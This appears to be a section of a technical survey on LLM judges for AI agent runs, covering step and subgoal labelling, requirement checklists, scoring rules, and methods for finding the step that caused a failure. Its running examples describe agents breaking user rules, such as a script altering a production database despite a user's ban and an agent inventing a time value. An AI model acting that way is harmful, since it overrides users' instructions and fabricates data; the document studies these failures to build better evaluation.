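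This test also uses the any-failure rule, since a run fails if it fails any of the six checks, so some of those violations may be false alarms. If each check wrongly failed 5% of clean runs, independently of the others, 26% of clean runs would fail at least one. That is close to the bottom of the reported range but far from the top. Cao and colleagues also examined 131 cases by hand and found characteristic violations for each agent and flaws in the benchmark.

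Deciding which violations should count is partly a matter of judgment. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looked for procedural violations in τ²-Bench runs with perfect scores. In one group of runs, 449 of the 723 violations were messages that combined text to the user with a tool call, which the system's rules forbade. AgentProcessBench tells its judges to excuse that behaviour. Breaking this rule probably matters less than refunding a customer without checking eligibility, but a single violation count weights the two equally.

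Success also doesn't show that the agent repaired its mistakes. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) restored environments to the moment after real agent errors and had other agents continue. In AppWorld, a simulated set of personal apps, 40 of the 84 successful continuations left the original error in place, including cases with a duplicate payment. In τ²-Bench, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 errors when given a repair plan, but didn't meet the user's goal in any of those runs.

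A judge watching a live agent shouldn't assume that the agent will correct an error just because it can. Without help, the best agent that Dokme and colleagues tested fully recovered from only 16% of errors, though some errors were impossible to fix. In *UndoBench* (2026), which injects faults, agents completed 83.5% of tasks normally but recovered from the fault in only 46.7% of those tasks.

### Labels that keep the error and the repair

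A single score per step can't show both that an agent made a mistake and that it later fixed it. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) has separate labels for errors and reversions, alongside useful, mechanical and redundant steps. But it is designed for reasoning, and none of its labels covers harm to the outside world. Dokme and colleagues come closer to what an agent judge needs by scoring separately whether the agent corrected the error, finished the task, left protected data intact and told the user what had happened.

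Applied to a whole run, the same idea gives three marks per step:

| Step | Error? | Repaired? | Forbidden or lasting harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21: edit breaks a test | Yes | Yes, at step 24 | No |
| 47: script alters the production database | Yes | No | Yes |
| 47, good version: script alters a test copy | No | – | No |

Let $e_t$, $r_t$ and $h_t$ be 1 when the answers for step $t$ are yes, and 0 otherwise. A simple rule is then

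$$\text{fail if, for any } t,\quad h_t=1 \ \text{ or }\ (e_t=1 \text{ and } r_t=0).$$

This fails the bad version of the billing run and passes the good one. It would also fail a run for an uncorrected formatting error, so $e_t$ should count only errors that affect the result.

Having the judge mark which errors were repaired can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose a good run contains one mistake that the agent recovered from, and the judge detects 80% of errors. A rule that rejects a run for any failed step would reject at least 80% of such runs, and more if the judge were more sensitive. If repaired errors don't count and the judge recognises 90% of real repairs, the mistake causes a rejection only 8% of the time. But the judge will sometimes see a repair that didn't happen. If it does so for 10% of the unrepaired errors it detects, it catches 72% of unrepaired errors instead of 80%.

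The marks also become available at different times. Dokme and colleagues examined 30 BFCL runs state by state and could pinpoint when nine errors became impossible to fix. In all nine cases, this happened at the mistaken action itself, so a judge could often mark lasting harm straight away. The judge has to wait until the end of the run to mark a repair, partly because agents sometimes undo their own repairs. In 13 of the 84 BFCL runs where an agent with a repair plan had corrected the error, the agent later reversed the correction.

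Deciding what counts as lasting harm is difficult. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes of action, from reading data to actions whose effects nobody can undo. An action is fully reversible only if someone recorded the earlier state, the agent can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A backup of the billing database would meet the first condition, but not the third if customers had already received wrong invoices.

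Sufi reviewed the draft classes for 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. The new ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools, and 67 of the other 73 were rated as harder to undo than in the draft. Some of the disagreement was about whether outsiders might see a change and who had the authority to reverse it. A transcript often doesn't contain that information, so the designer may have to give the judge a list of the actions that count as irreversible.

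## Tests that judge subgoals and task requirements

A designer can also split the task into requirements instead of splitting the transcript. The judge looks for evidence of each requirement anywhere in the run and gives a separate verdict on each. The transcript is still just as long, so the judge has to reread it for each requirement, check all the requirements in one pass, or search for the relevant parts.

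### DevAI and ToolSandbox

An early example is DevAI, the set of 55 coding tasks that Zhuge and colleagues used in *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2024). Its requirements depend on one another. In one task, the agent must write a script that hides text in images, then use it to save images at 1080p resolution, and then make images that hide the word "FUTURE".

Three experts checked the work of three coding agents and agreed on a verdict for every requirement. The paper scores these verdicts in three ways. When it counts dependencies, an agent earns credit for a requirement only if it also met everything that requirement depends on.

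| Agent | Requirements met, ignoring dependencies | Requirements met, counting dependencies | Tasks with every requirement met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Pilot | 44.8% | 29.0% | 1.8% |
| OpenHands | 42.9% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| MetaGPT | 22.1% | 6.6% | 0% |

The last column hardly distinguishes the agents, since 1.8% is a single task. Counting dependencies removes 70% of MetaGPT's credit, so most of the requirements it met depended on others it failed.

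Even with a written list of requirements, pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of them before discussing their verdicts. The paper's judge, which could inspect the project files, matched the experts' final consensus on 84% to 92% of the requirements.

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *ToolSandbox*, added events that must not happen. Each of their 1,032 scenarios has milestones, such as turning on mobile service before sending a text message, and some have "minefields". Software compares each milestone with the state of the databases and the tool calls after every turn, and gives a similarity from 0 to 1. It then finds the matching of milestones to turns that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity, $M$. If $m$ is the same quantity for the minefields, the score is

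$$\text{score} = M \times \mathbf{1}[m=0].$$

An agent that triggers any minefield scores zero. In one scenario, the agent needs the current time but has no tool to get it. GPT-4 triggered a minefield by inventing a time and using it in a calculation.

An agent can avoid every minefield by doing nothing. Mistral-7B often failed to call any tools, so it had the highest score of all 13 models on the impossible tasks, 76.8, but only 29.8 overall. A prohibition should therefore be able to lower a score but not raise it. Under a related rule in the judge prompt of *DRACO* (2026), a conditional requirement scores 0, rather than +1 (pass) or −1 (fail), if its condition was never met.

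### How OSWorld-Pro labels a run

OSWorld-Pro, the benchmark of computer-use tasks by Wang and colleagues, combines subgoals with step labels. It has 305 tasks, 2,814 subgoals and 67,264 human labels, which took more than 5,000 hours of work. A language model broke each task into subgoals, and people corrected the lists and dropped tasks whose subgoals didn't depend on one another in sequence.

Annotators then gave every step four labels. In the example from their guidelines, the agent has to open a presentation, add a slide at the end, title it "Closing remarks" and save the file under a new name. The step being labeled is a click on "New Slide".

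| Label | Question | Answer for this click |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Which subgoal is the step working towards? | Adding a slide |
| Feasibility | Does the environment allow the agent to complete that subgoal? | Yes |
| Progress | Did the step visibly advance it? | Yes |
| Completion | Did the step fully achieve it for the first time? | Yes, if the slide appears in the right place |

A step can't make progress on an infeasible subgoal, and rechecking finished work doesn't count as progress. A subgoal counts as completed for the whole run if any step completed it.

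The judge labels all the steps in one call, using the same set of labels. The table compares GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort with human reviewers who labelled the runs before seeing the annotators' answers. The first four rows give macro-F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" so that the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. Each of these labels counts only where the one before it was right. The last row gives the percentage of subgoals with the correct final status.

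| What the label covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Feasibility | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Progress | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Completion | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Final status of the subgoal | 94.1 | 95.6 |

### Why completion is easier to judge

Completing a subgoal usually leaves something visible, such as a new slide or a saved file, so the judge only needs to find when it appears. To judge feasibility, it has to work out what could still happen. If the agent can't find a menu option, the option may not exist, or it may be in a submenu the agent hasn't opened. GPT-5.6 Sol marked 5.1% of cases infeasible and people marked 15.3%, so it found at most a third of the cases that people marked infeasible.

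Whether a step counts as progress depends on how the judge defines progress. Wang and colleagues give the example that a judge could reasonably label a step either as progress or not if it adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug.

Ambiguity can't explain the whole gap, though, because people agreed with each other much more than the judge agreed with them. The instructions may explain some of the gap. Annotators had detailed definitions of each label, but the published judge prompt asks for feasibility, progress and completion without defining them. A judge may count a second look at a finished chart as progress because the prompt doesn't include the rule against it.

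When GPT-5.6 Sol went from no reasoning to maximum effort, its completion score rose from 67.8 to 94.3, but its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9. A team using such a judge can rely fairly heavily on its completion labels, but should check its feasibility and progress labels against human labels before drawing conclusions from them.

### What subgoals show about agents

Wang and colleagues used this judge to compare agents, counting only subgoals that people had marked feasible when they calculated success on whole tasks.

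| Agent, at maximum effort | Tasks with all subgoals completed | Subgoals completed | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps spent per infeasible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 6.7 | 12.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 89.2% | 9.9 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 4.9 | 17.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% | 5.6 | 26.8 |

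The Claude models lead on whole tasks, but the GPT models lead on subgoals. Opus 5 seems to fail fewer tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but to miss more of the subgoals in the tasks it fails. If every task had the same number of subgoals, Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in its failed tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 27%. However, the differences on whole tasks are small, and each agent attempted each task only once.

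A run can also complete every subgoal and still be wasteful. In one such run, Opus 5 got stuck several times, once for 59 steps of irrelevant actions. The run still gets full marks on a subgoal list, which is fair if the only question is whether the agent finished. But the extra steps cost money and may have side effects that no subgoal covers. A team that cares about efficiency can count steps per subgoal separately, as Wang and colleagues do.

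### Combining the requirements

Let $c_j$ be 1 if the agent met requirement $j$ and 0 otherwise, let the weights $w_j$ add up to 1, and let $A(j)$ be everything that requirement $j$ depends on, directly or indirectly. The main combination rules are then

$$\text{all met} = \prod_j c_j, \qquad \text{weighted share} = \sum_j w_j c_j, \qquad \text{dependency credit} = \sum_j w_j c_j \prod_{i\in A(j)} c_i.$$

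If the requirements form a single chain, dependency credit counts only those before the first unmet one. Suppose a chain has ten equally weighted requirements and the judge marks only the third as unmet. The weighted share is 90%, dependency credit is 20%, and the run fails under the all-met rule.

That pattern of verdicts should also make a designer suspicious. If the last seven requirements really depended on the third, the agent could not have met them without meeting the third. Either the judge overlooked evidence that the agent met the third requirement, or the agent found a way around it. Rechecking that one verdict is worthwhile before deducting 70 points over a possible mistake.

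The all-met rule fails a transcript if any requirement is judged unmet, just as the any-failure rule fails it if any chunk is judged a failure. If the judge wrongly marks met requirements as unmet 2% of the time, and its errors are independent, a transcript that meets all nine of its requirements has a 17% chance of being failed. With the same error rate over fifty chunks, the false-alarm rate is 64%.

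The scoring rule changes what a score means. On *MyPCBench* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of personal-assistant tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 81.8% with partial credit but met every requirement on only 55.4% of tasks. Partial credit is more useful for comparing or training weak agents, because their scores are often close to zero when every requirement must be met, but it is a poor measure of how often users get what they asked for.

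### Evidence that a list helps

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on false passes and false alarms. They wrote an average of 6.1 requirements for each of 200 long web tasks, and had a judge check each requirement in a separate call that included the whole run. People graded the same requirements on 120 runs by Claude Opus 4.6. For 92.6% of runs, the judge agreed with them on whether every requirement was met, compared with 75.2% for a judge that gave one overall verdict.

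The published scores imply that the requirement judge accepted about 13% of the bad runs and rejected about 3% of the good ones. The overall judge accepted about 17% of the bad runs and rejected about 30% of the good ones, so most of the requirement judge's advantage came from rejecting fewer good runs. But a run counted as good only if people marked every listed requirement as met. This favours the judge that had the list, and the comparison can't reveal requirements that the list left out.

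*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026) compared scores from requirement lists with the results of official software checks. The judge marks each requirement yes or no, or abstains if the log doesn't contain enough evidence, and the score is the share of decided requirements marked yes. Counting ties as half, passing runs outscored failing ones 68.9% of the time, compared with 61.9% when the same model gave a single overall score. The confidence interval for the difference just includes zero.

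Asking the same five general questions about every task gave 61.3%, no better than the single score. So any benefit seems to come from fitting the requirements to the task, not just from asking several questions. Even with fitted requirements, the judge doesn't always follow the evidence. When Qin and colleagues replaced the decisive evidence for a "yes" with a plausible wrong value, the judge still answered "yes" 22% of the time.

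One can also split the judging by type of question. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses separate judges for matters such as the plan, the tool calls and the consistency of the steps. Together they caught 95% of 281 labelled errors, while a single judge caught 55%. However, several of these judges raised many flags that didn't match a labelled error of their type, so failing a run whenever any judge flags it would probably reject many good runs. These judges also look for faults in how the agent worked, whereas a requirement list can ignore faults that didn't affect the result.

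### The billing run with a checklist

In the billing example, a model that reads only the opening request might list these requirements:

1. The agent finds the cause of the billing fault.
2. The billing code no longer has the fault.
3. The tests pass.
4. The agent reports the result.

The run meets all four requirements, so it passes. The broken test at step 21 doesn't affect the result, because no requirement covers tests in the middle of the run. The main strength of judging requirements is that an agent can explore, make mistakes and fix them without losing credit. The evidence can also come from any part of the run, such as the test result at step 24 for the third requirement.

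But the script at step 47 doesn't lower the score either. The run fails only if the list has a fifth item, "production database untouched". The user gave that instruction at step 4, so a list written before the run would not include it. Writing the list beforehand prevents anyone from fitting it to what a particular agent did. A designer can keep most of that protection by letting a model add items after reading only the user's later messages.

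Even with the fifth requirement on the list, the run scores 80% when all requirements are weighted equally. It also scores 80% under dependency credit, because no other requirement depends on the database staying untouched. The prohibition therefore has to work as a veto, as minefields do in ToolSandbox.

The fifth item also differs from the others in when it has to be true. Let $q_j(t)$ be 1 if the condition in requirement $j$ holds at step $t$, and let $T$ be the last step.

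| Kind of requirement | Example | Met if |
|---|---|---|
| True at the end | The tests pass | $q_j(T)=1$ |
| Happens at some point | The agent runs the full test suite | $\max_t q_j(t)=1$ |
| Never broken | The production database is untouched | $\min_t q_j(t)=1$ |

These are the last-score, maximum and minimum rules again, applied over time to one requirement. Using the wrong one causes errors. For example, if the user told the agent not to change the production database, and the agent changed it but later restored it from a backup, a check of the final state would miss the violation.

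### What a list gets wrong

OSWorld-Pro counts a subgoal as completed after one completion label, even if the agent later undoes it. If an agent inserts a chart and then accidentally deletes it while styling the document, the chart subgoal still counts as completed. The labelling rules also let each step target only the previous step's subgoal or the next one in the list, so a step can't be labelled as returning to an earlier subgoal to repair it. People and the judge follow the same rule, so high agreement between them doesn't show whether the rule causes mistakes.

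Other problems come from how the list describes success. An agent that changes a setting with a command will fail a requirement to change it through a particular menu. The judge prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) explicitly covers agents that reach the required state by other means, and later steps that undo a requirement. It is simpler to write requirements as results, and to name a method only if the user asked for it.

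**Missing requirements** are harder to fix. In one run that Qin and colleagues scored, the log had evidence that all nine requirements were met, but the official check rejected the file the agent saved. On SWE-bench Verified, they paired a successful run with an unsuccessful one for each issue, and both runs got the same score in 58 of the 74 pairs they could compare. The judge abstained on 42% of the items because the logs contained too little evidence. In one pair, both runs met every requirement drawn from the issue, so only the hidden tests distinguished them.

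A run's result can depend heavily on how the rule treats abstentions. Qin and colleagues leave abstentions out of the score, so a run can score 100% even if the judge could decide only a few items. CRATE, the two-stage judge for phone tasks, instead fails a run if any condition is unclear. A third option is to send runs with abstentions to a person or to a judge that can inspect the files.

Harms that nobody listed are the most serious gap, but a narrow check can also miss a listed harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) describes a check that looks for stolen data at one file path and misses it when the agent writes the same data under another name.

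They gave judges a general list of types of harm instead. In two test environments with 66 confirmed harms, a judge that read the transcript found 53% of them, and a judge that inspected only the state the agent left behind found 91%. Flagging a run if either judge reported harm caught 94%. But on 86 harmless runs from a third environment, the transcript judge raised 6 false alarms and the state judge raised 14, so the same rule would wrongly flag between 16% and 23% of those runs.

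A designer could combine a specific list for the user's request with a separate review for harm, as Rosset and colleagues do. In the billing example, a reviewer that compared the production database before and after the run could find the altered records even if the list didn't include them. The reviewer would still need the user's message from step 4 to determine that the change was forbidden.

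## Tests of finding the step that caused a failure

A reviewer that compares a database before and after a run may find altered records, but to fix the agent, a developer also has to know which step altered them. Researchers call finding that step failure attribution. It's harder than deciding whether a run failed, because one mistake can make dozens of later steps look wrong too.

### What makes an error decisive

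Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause of a failure by a counterfactual. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if the run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run and a step $t$ at which an agent made a mistake. Replace that action with a correct one, keep everything before it, let the rest of the run change in response, and call the result $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is decisive if the new run succeeds, and the cause is the earliest decisive error:

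$$t^*=\min\{t : Z(\tau)=1 \ \text{ and } \ Z(\tau^{(t)})=0\}.$$

In the billing example, step 47 caused the failure. If the agent had run its script on a test copy then, the production database would be intact and the run would be good. Correcting the broken test at step 21 wouldn't help, because the agent repaired it at step 24 and would presumably still run the script at step 47.

That answer depends on who acts after the correction. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions are adjusted to be correct as well. Taken literally, this assumption makes step 21 decisive too, because an agent that does everything right from step 22 onwards never alters the production database. Under the definition, the first mistake of any kind then counts as the cause of the failure, however harmless it was.

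*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead has the original system continue from the corrected step. This avoids the problem, but the result then depends partly on chance. If an agent succeeds 40% of the time from some point without any correction, one successful replay is weak evidence that the correction mattered. An evaluator would have to replay the run several times both with and without the correction, then compare the success rates.

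### Labels without replay

In most datasets, the labels come from people who read the transcript and judge what a replay would have shown. An actual replay would require restoring every file, account and web page to its state at the step in question, and someone would have to write a correct action for each suspected mistake. For Zhang and colleagues' Who&When dataset, three experts spent 84 hours labeling 184 failed runs, or about 27 minutes per run. They marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain.

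The experts' instructions also differed from the definition. The experts first chose the agent that made the most serious mistake, and then a step by that agent, whereas the formula defines the step as the earliest decisive error by any agent. They had to name an agent even if none had made an obvious mistake.

Longer runs are harder for people too. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 22 graduate students label runs with a median length of 145 steps. When two students labelled the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. If students rarely made the same mistake, this rate of agreement implies that each found the right step about 63% of the time. Two experts then settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more accurate than that.

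In one of their cases, a user asked for a three-day trip within a budget of $1,200. At step 73 of 223, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as prices for two nights, and it carried the error into the final plan. The flights cost $596 and the hotel actually cost $634, so the plan was over budget, and the label gives step 73 as the cause of the failure. But the benchmark's software had already failed the plan for violating common-sense rules and never ran its budget check, so correcting the price in a replay might not have made the run succeed.

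Datasets can also make the task look more clear-cut than it is. For *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people label each of 110 long coding runs and kept the 86 on which at least two chose the same step. The 24 runs they dropped were presumably the hardest to diagnose. Their annotators also saw causes proposed by three language models. On customer-service runs, the final label matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's proposal 76.8% of the time, which may be because the proposals were good, because the annotators anchored on them, or both.

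### Three ways to search a failed run

The runs in Who&When come from 127 systems in which several agents with different roles take turns. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which have at most 10 steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system, and have between 5 and 130 steps. The judge has to name both the responsible agent and the decisive step.

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures:

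- **All at once.** The judge reads the whole log in one call and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step.** The judge reads step 1, then steps 1–2, then steps 1–3, and so on. Each time it answers whether the newest step contains an error that could hinder the task. The search ends at the first "yes" and returns that step.
- **Binary search.** The judge reads the log and says which half contains the most critical mistake. It then reads only that half and chooses again, until one step is left.

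The table gives the percentage of the judge's answers that were correct. The judge was GPT-4o, and it wasn't given the correct answer to the agents' task. The last column gives the cost of reading the Magentic-One runs.

| Procedure | Agent, automatic teams | Step, automatic teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 | 17,106 |
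| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 | 87,720 |
| Binary search | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 | 34,659 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 | – |

On the short runs, every procedure was worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the failure. On the Magentic-One runs, step-by-step reading appears more than twice as accurate as reading all at once, but it found the step in only about five runs, compared with about two. Telling the judge the task's correct answer raised the step accuracy of step-by-step reading to 25.5% on the short runs but didn't help on the long ones.

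Reading the whole transcript at once was clearly better at naming the agent responsible, which requires comparing what several agents did. It was also better at getting close to the right step. On the Magentic-One runs, it came within five steps of the labelled cause 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step reading and 36.2% for binary search. The paper's headline figures of 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps are averages for two different procedures, so no single judge achieved both.

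The costs follow from the algorithms. If a log has $n$ steps of $T$ tokens each, reading it all at once takes about $nT$ tokens. Binary search takes about $2nT$, since each range is half the length of the one before. Step-by-step reading that stops at step $t$ takes

$$T\,\frac{t(t+1)}{2},$$

because the judge rereads the whole prefix each time. If it reads a 100-step log to the end, it processes about 50 times as much text as a single reading.

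Zhang and colleagues also combined two of the procedures. The judge first read the whole transcript and named the agent at fault, then went through only that agent's steps. This found the right step in 12.3% of the Magentic-One runs, up from 7.9% for step-by-step reading alone (both averaged over judging with and without the task's answer). But it used 149,177 tokens per run, nearly nine times as many as a single reading.

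### Where the searches go wrong

Step-by-step reading has the same weakness as the any-failure rule, since one stray flag ends the search. If the judge flags a clean step with probability $f$ and the decisive step with probability $d$, and its flags are independent, it finds a cause at step $t$ with probability

$$d(1-f)^{t-1}.$$

With $d=0.8$ and $f=0.02$, that is 67% for a cause at step 10, 30% at step 50 and 11% at step 100.

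Real mistakes can also end the search too early. Qi and colleagues had people mark every error in 50 failed runs and found 381, or 7.6 per run. The agents later repaired 62% of the 331 errors that weren't the labelled cause. Another 31% persisted until the end, and 7% stayed uncorrected but had no effect. The annotators agreed only moderately, so these shares are rough. A judge that sees only the steps so far can't tell these groups apart, so in the billing run it would probably stop at step 21 and never reach step 47.

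Binary search requires the judge to tell which half of the log contains the step that caused the failure, and often this isn't clear from either half. The first half may contain a plausible-looking mistake and the second half the obvious errors that result from it, so the judge is drawn to the second half. It can't go back after a wrong choice. A 128-step log takes seven choices, and if each is right 80% of the time, the search ends at the right step 21% of the time.

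A judge can pick the right range of steps and still lose evidence it needs. In the billing run, the script at step 47 is a violation because of the user's ban at step 4. If the judge correctly picks steps 31–60, its later calls no longer include that ban.

Better models have changed some of these results. Zhang, Feng and colleagues ran the three procedures and two later methods on the same 184 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and got step accuracies of 30.4% to 36.4%, while GPT-4o had stayed below 20% with all three procedures. Step-by-step reading has also lost its lead. On 200 of the longer LongRCA runs, four of five newer models found the exact step more often when reading all at once than when reading step by step. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 17.0% all at once, 15.5% with binary search and 13.0% step by step.

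### LongRCA Bench: causes far from the end

LongRCA Bench contains 1,140 failed runs from five sources, covering software repair, terminal tasks, travel planning, service tasks and web browsing. The median length ranges from 51 steps for the service tasks in VitaBench to 257.5 for the coding tasks in SWE-bench Pro, compared with 10 in Who&When. After the step that caused the failure, runs continue for a median of 24 to 186 more steps, depending on the source.

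The label is the earliest step that introduces a decisive error the agents never repair. Later steps that only carry out or repeat the error don't count. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second follows it, the instruction is the cause.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared six methods using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. ECHO combines summaries at several levels of detail with a vote among judges. FALAT traces dependencies between steps. RCTA, their own method, has a model summarise segments of the log and propose suspicious steps. It then retrieves the original text of up to 80 of those steps, adds the instructions the agents were following, and prompts a model for a final answer. The table shows how often each method named the exact step, by run length.

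| Method | All runs | 10–63 steps | 64–129 | 130–172 | 173–220 | 221–728 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 7.6 | 21.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Step by step | 5.3 | 13.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Binary search | 3.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| ECHO | 13.2 | 27.9 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 7.9 | 6.1 |
| FALAT | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| RCTA | 24.1 | 34.8 | 18.5 | 21.2 | 18.6 | 23.6 |

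Every method did best on the shortest runs. The score for reading the whole run at once fell from 21.4% on the shortest runs to about 2% on the longest, while RCTA's score fell at first and then levelled off. The length groups contain different kinds of task, so length may not be the only reason. Within the travel and service tasks, though, all six methods did worse on the logs with the most text than on those with the least. The distance between the cause and the end of the run had no consistent effect.

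Naming the responsible role was hard as well. Always guessing the role most often responsible for failures in each source would be right 40.3% of the time. RCTA was right 51.1% of the time, and the other five methods all scored below 28%.

RCTA is a form of two-stage judging in which the second judge can read original text, so a test can show whether it misses the cause when retrieving text or when choosing the step. In a test on 200 runs, the retrieved text included the labelled step 63% of the time, but the final answer was right only 28% of the time, so RCTA often retrieved the labelled step and still gave the wrong answer. Its answers were also unstable. When the researchers ran RCTA three times on 30 runs, any two attempts chose the same step only 50% to 57% of the time.

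Adding the earlier instructions seems to help only where an instruction caused the failure. In 41 coding and terminal runs that failed because of a handoff from one agent to another, accuracy was 51.2% with the earlier instructions and 24.4% without them. In 39 similar runs that failed for other reasons, it was 28.2% either way. This part of the method would not help with a single agent that gives no instructions to others.

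### Following an error to its effects

TrajDebug first collects all the errors it can find, then looks for the one that caused the failure. At each step, the judge looks for a conflict between something the agent committed to and an instruction, an earlier observation or the agent's own words. The judge must quote both sides, or the method discards the finding. The judge reads nearby steps in detail and distant ones in shortened form.

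The method next groups conflicts about the same thing and checks what happened to each error. It keeps an error as a possible cause if the agent never resolved it and it had an irreversible or continuing effect, or if resolving it took more than half the run. The judge then picks the cause from that shortlist. In the billing run, the method would drop the broken test, because the agent repaired it, and keep the database change.

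In an example from Qi and colleagues, an AI agent handling a 49-step airline conversation offered at step 25 to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the rules required the same cabin on both flights. Its payments then failed repeatedly until it handed the customer to a person. TrajDebug found 15 conflicts, grouped them into nine errors and kept four. One of the four was an earlier mistake about an insurance fee, and two were later payment errors. TrajDebug correctly chose step 25 as the cause of the failure, since the payment errors arose only because the agent was trying to carry out a forbidden plan.

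Across seven sets of failed runs, TrajDebug found the exact step 34.1% of the time, compared with 25.7% when the same model, Qwen3-235B, just read the transcript and answered. Among other models with simple prompting, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 31.3%. On the Magentic-One runs, however, TrajDebug scored 22.4%, lower than Claude Opus 4.6 with simple prompting, which scored 27.6%.

When Qi and colleagues replaced the shortened history with one that was simply cut off, average accuracy on two datasets fell from 38.6% to 17.6%, well below the 30.1% for simple prompting. A detailed procedure for judging errors can evidently reduce accuracy if the judge has lost the instructions and observations it needs to compare. Removing the check on whether errors were resolved lowered accuracy to 31.3%, so that check contributed most of the gain over simple prompting.

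An agent also retried the tasks it had failed, with the diagnoses as advice. Its average success rate rose from 78.1% to 88.9%. Advice from a simple one-prompt diagnosis raised it to 87.3%, so the better diagnoses added little. The test didn't include retries without advice, some of which would probably have succeeded too.

In *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a model first writes a description of how the task should go. It works from the task, the agents' roles and the wrong final answer, but not the steps in between, so that the agents' mistaken reasoning can't influence the description. FALAT then summarises the run in windows, selects suspicious steps and labels how each pair of them is linked. For example, a later step may build on an earlier one, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error.

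FALAT uses these labels to drop errors that the agent corrected or never used, and to trace inherited errors back to their source. It keeps the top three candidates, and the model judges whether fixing each one would restore the expected result. The model only reasons about the log and doesn't replay the run, so its judgments may be wrong in the same ways as a human label. Finally, FALAT compares its choice with the two steps on either side.

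### Scores from a model's internal states

Other methods score steps using a language model's internal activations instead of asking the model for a verdict. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAP, which learns from failed runs without labelled causes. An open-weight model reads each step, and SOAP averages the model's activations into one vector per step. Most steps are ordinary even in failed runs, so the main patterns among these vectors mostly reflect ordinary behaviour. SOAP selects a band of these patterns and gives a step a high error score $S$ if its vector matches them poorly.

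The step with the highest error score is often a late one. In one run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12 and then spent many steps trying to recover, and those later steps looked worse than the click. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this downstream contamination. To correct for it, SOAP uses the model's attention weights $w_{i,t}$, which measure how strongly step $t$ draws on an earlier step $i$, and passes error scores back along them:

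$$\tilde S_i = S_i+\gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}S_t}{\sum_{t>i}w_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose the cause scores 0.5 and two failed retries after it score 0.9 each. With $\gamma=0.6$, the cause rises to 1.04 and overtakes the last retry, which stays at 0.9 because nothing follows it. But the first retry rises to 1.44, because its own score is high and a bad step follows it. The formula therefore corrects for a conspicuous last step better than for a chain of bad steps.

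Accordingly, passing scores back helped most on the short Who&When runs, where it raised accuracy from 39.2% to 47.6%. Accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 34.5% on the Magentic-One runs and from 61.4% to 61.8% on a third dataset. SOAP also relies on some step labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled runs to choose the patterns, the model layers and $\gamma$.

ReCast does need labelled causes for training. Jin and colleagues first found that a model's final-layer activations barely distinguish the cause from other steps. They therefore select the layers that distinguish it best and measure how far each step departs from the average step in successful runs. A small network then uses these features from the whole run to rank the steps. They trained the network on 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. On Who&When, ReCast beat the strongest other method in their comparison by 5.7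 points on the short runs and 9.2 on the Magentic-One runs.

Who&When is the only dataset on which all four methods were tested, but the papers use different models. Three of the papers also tested CHIEF, an earlier method that builds a graph of causes from the log and searches backwards through it. The table compares each method's step accuracy with CHIEF's on the same runs with the same model.

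| Method | Model | Automatic teams | CHIEF | Magentic-One | CHIEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajDebug | Qwen3-235B | 48.4 | 41.3 | 22.4 | 19.0 |
| FALAT | MiniMax 2.5 | 46.0 | 37.3 | 25.9 | 17.0 |
| SOAP | Qwen3.5-9B | 47.6 | 28.6 | 34.5 | 3.4 |

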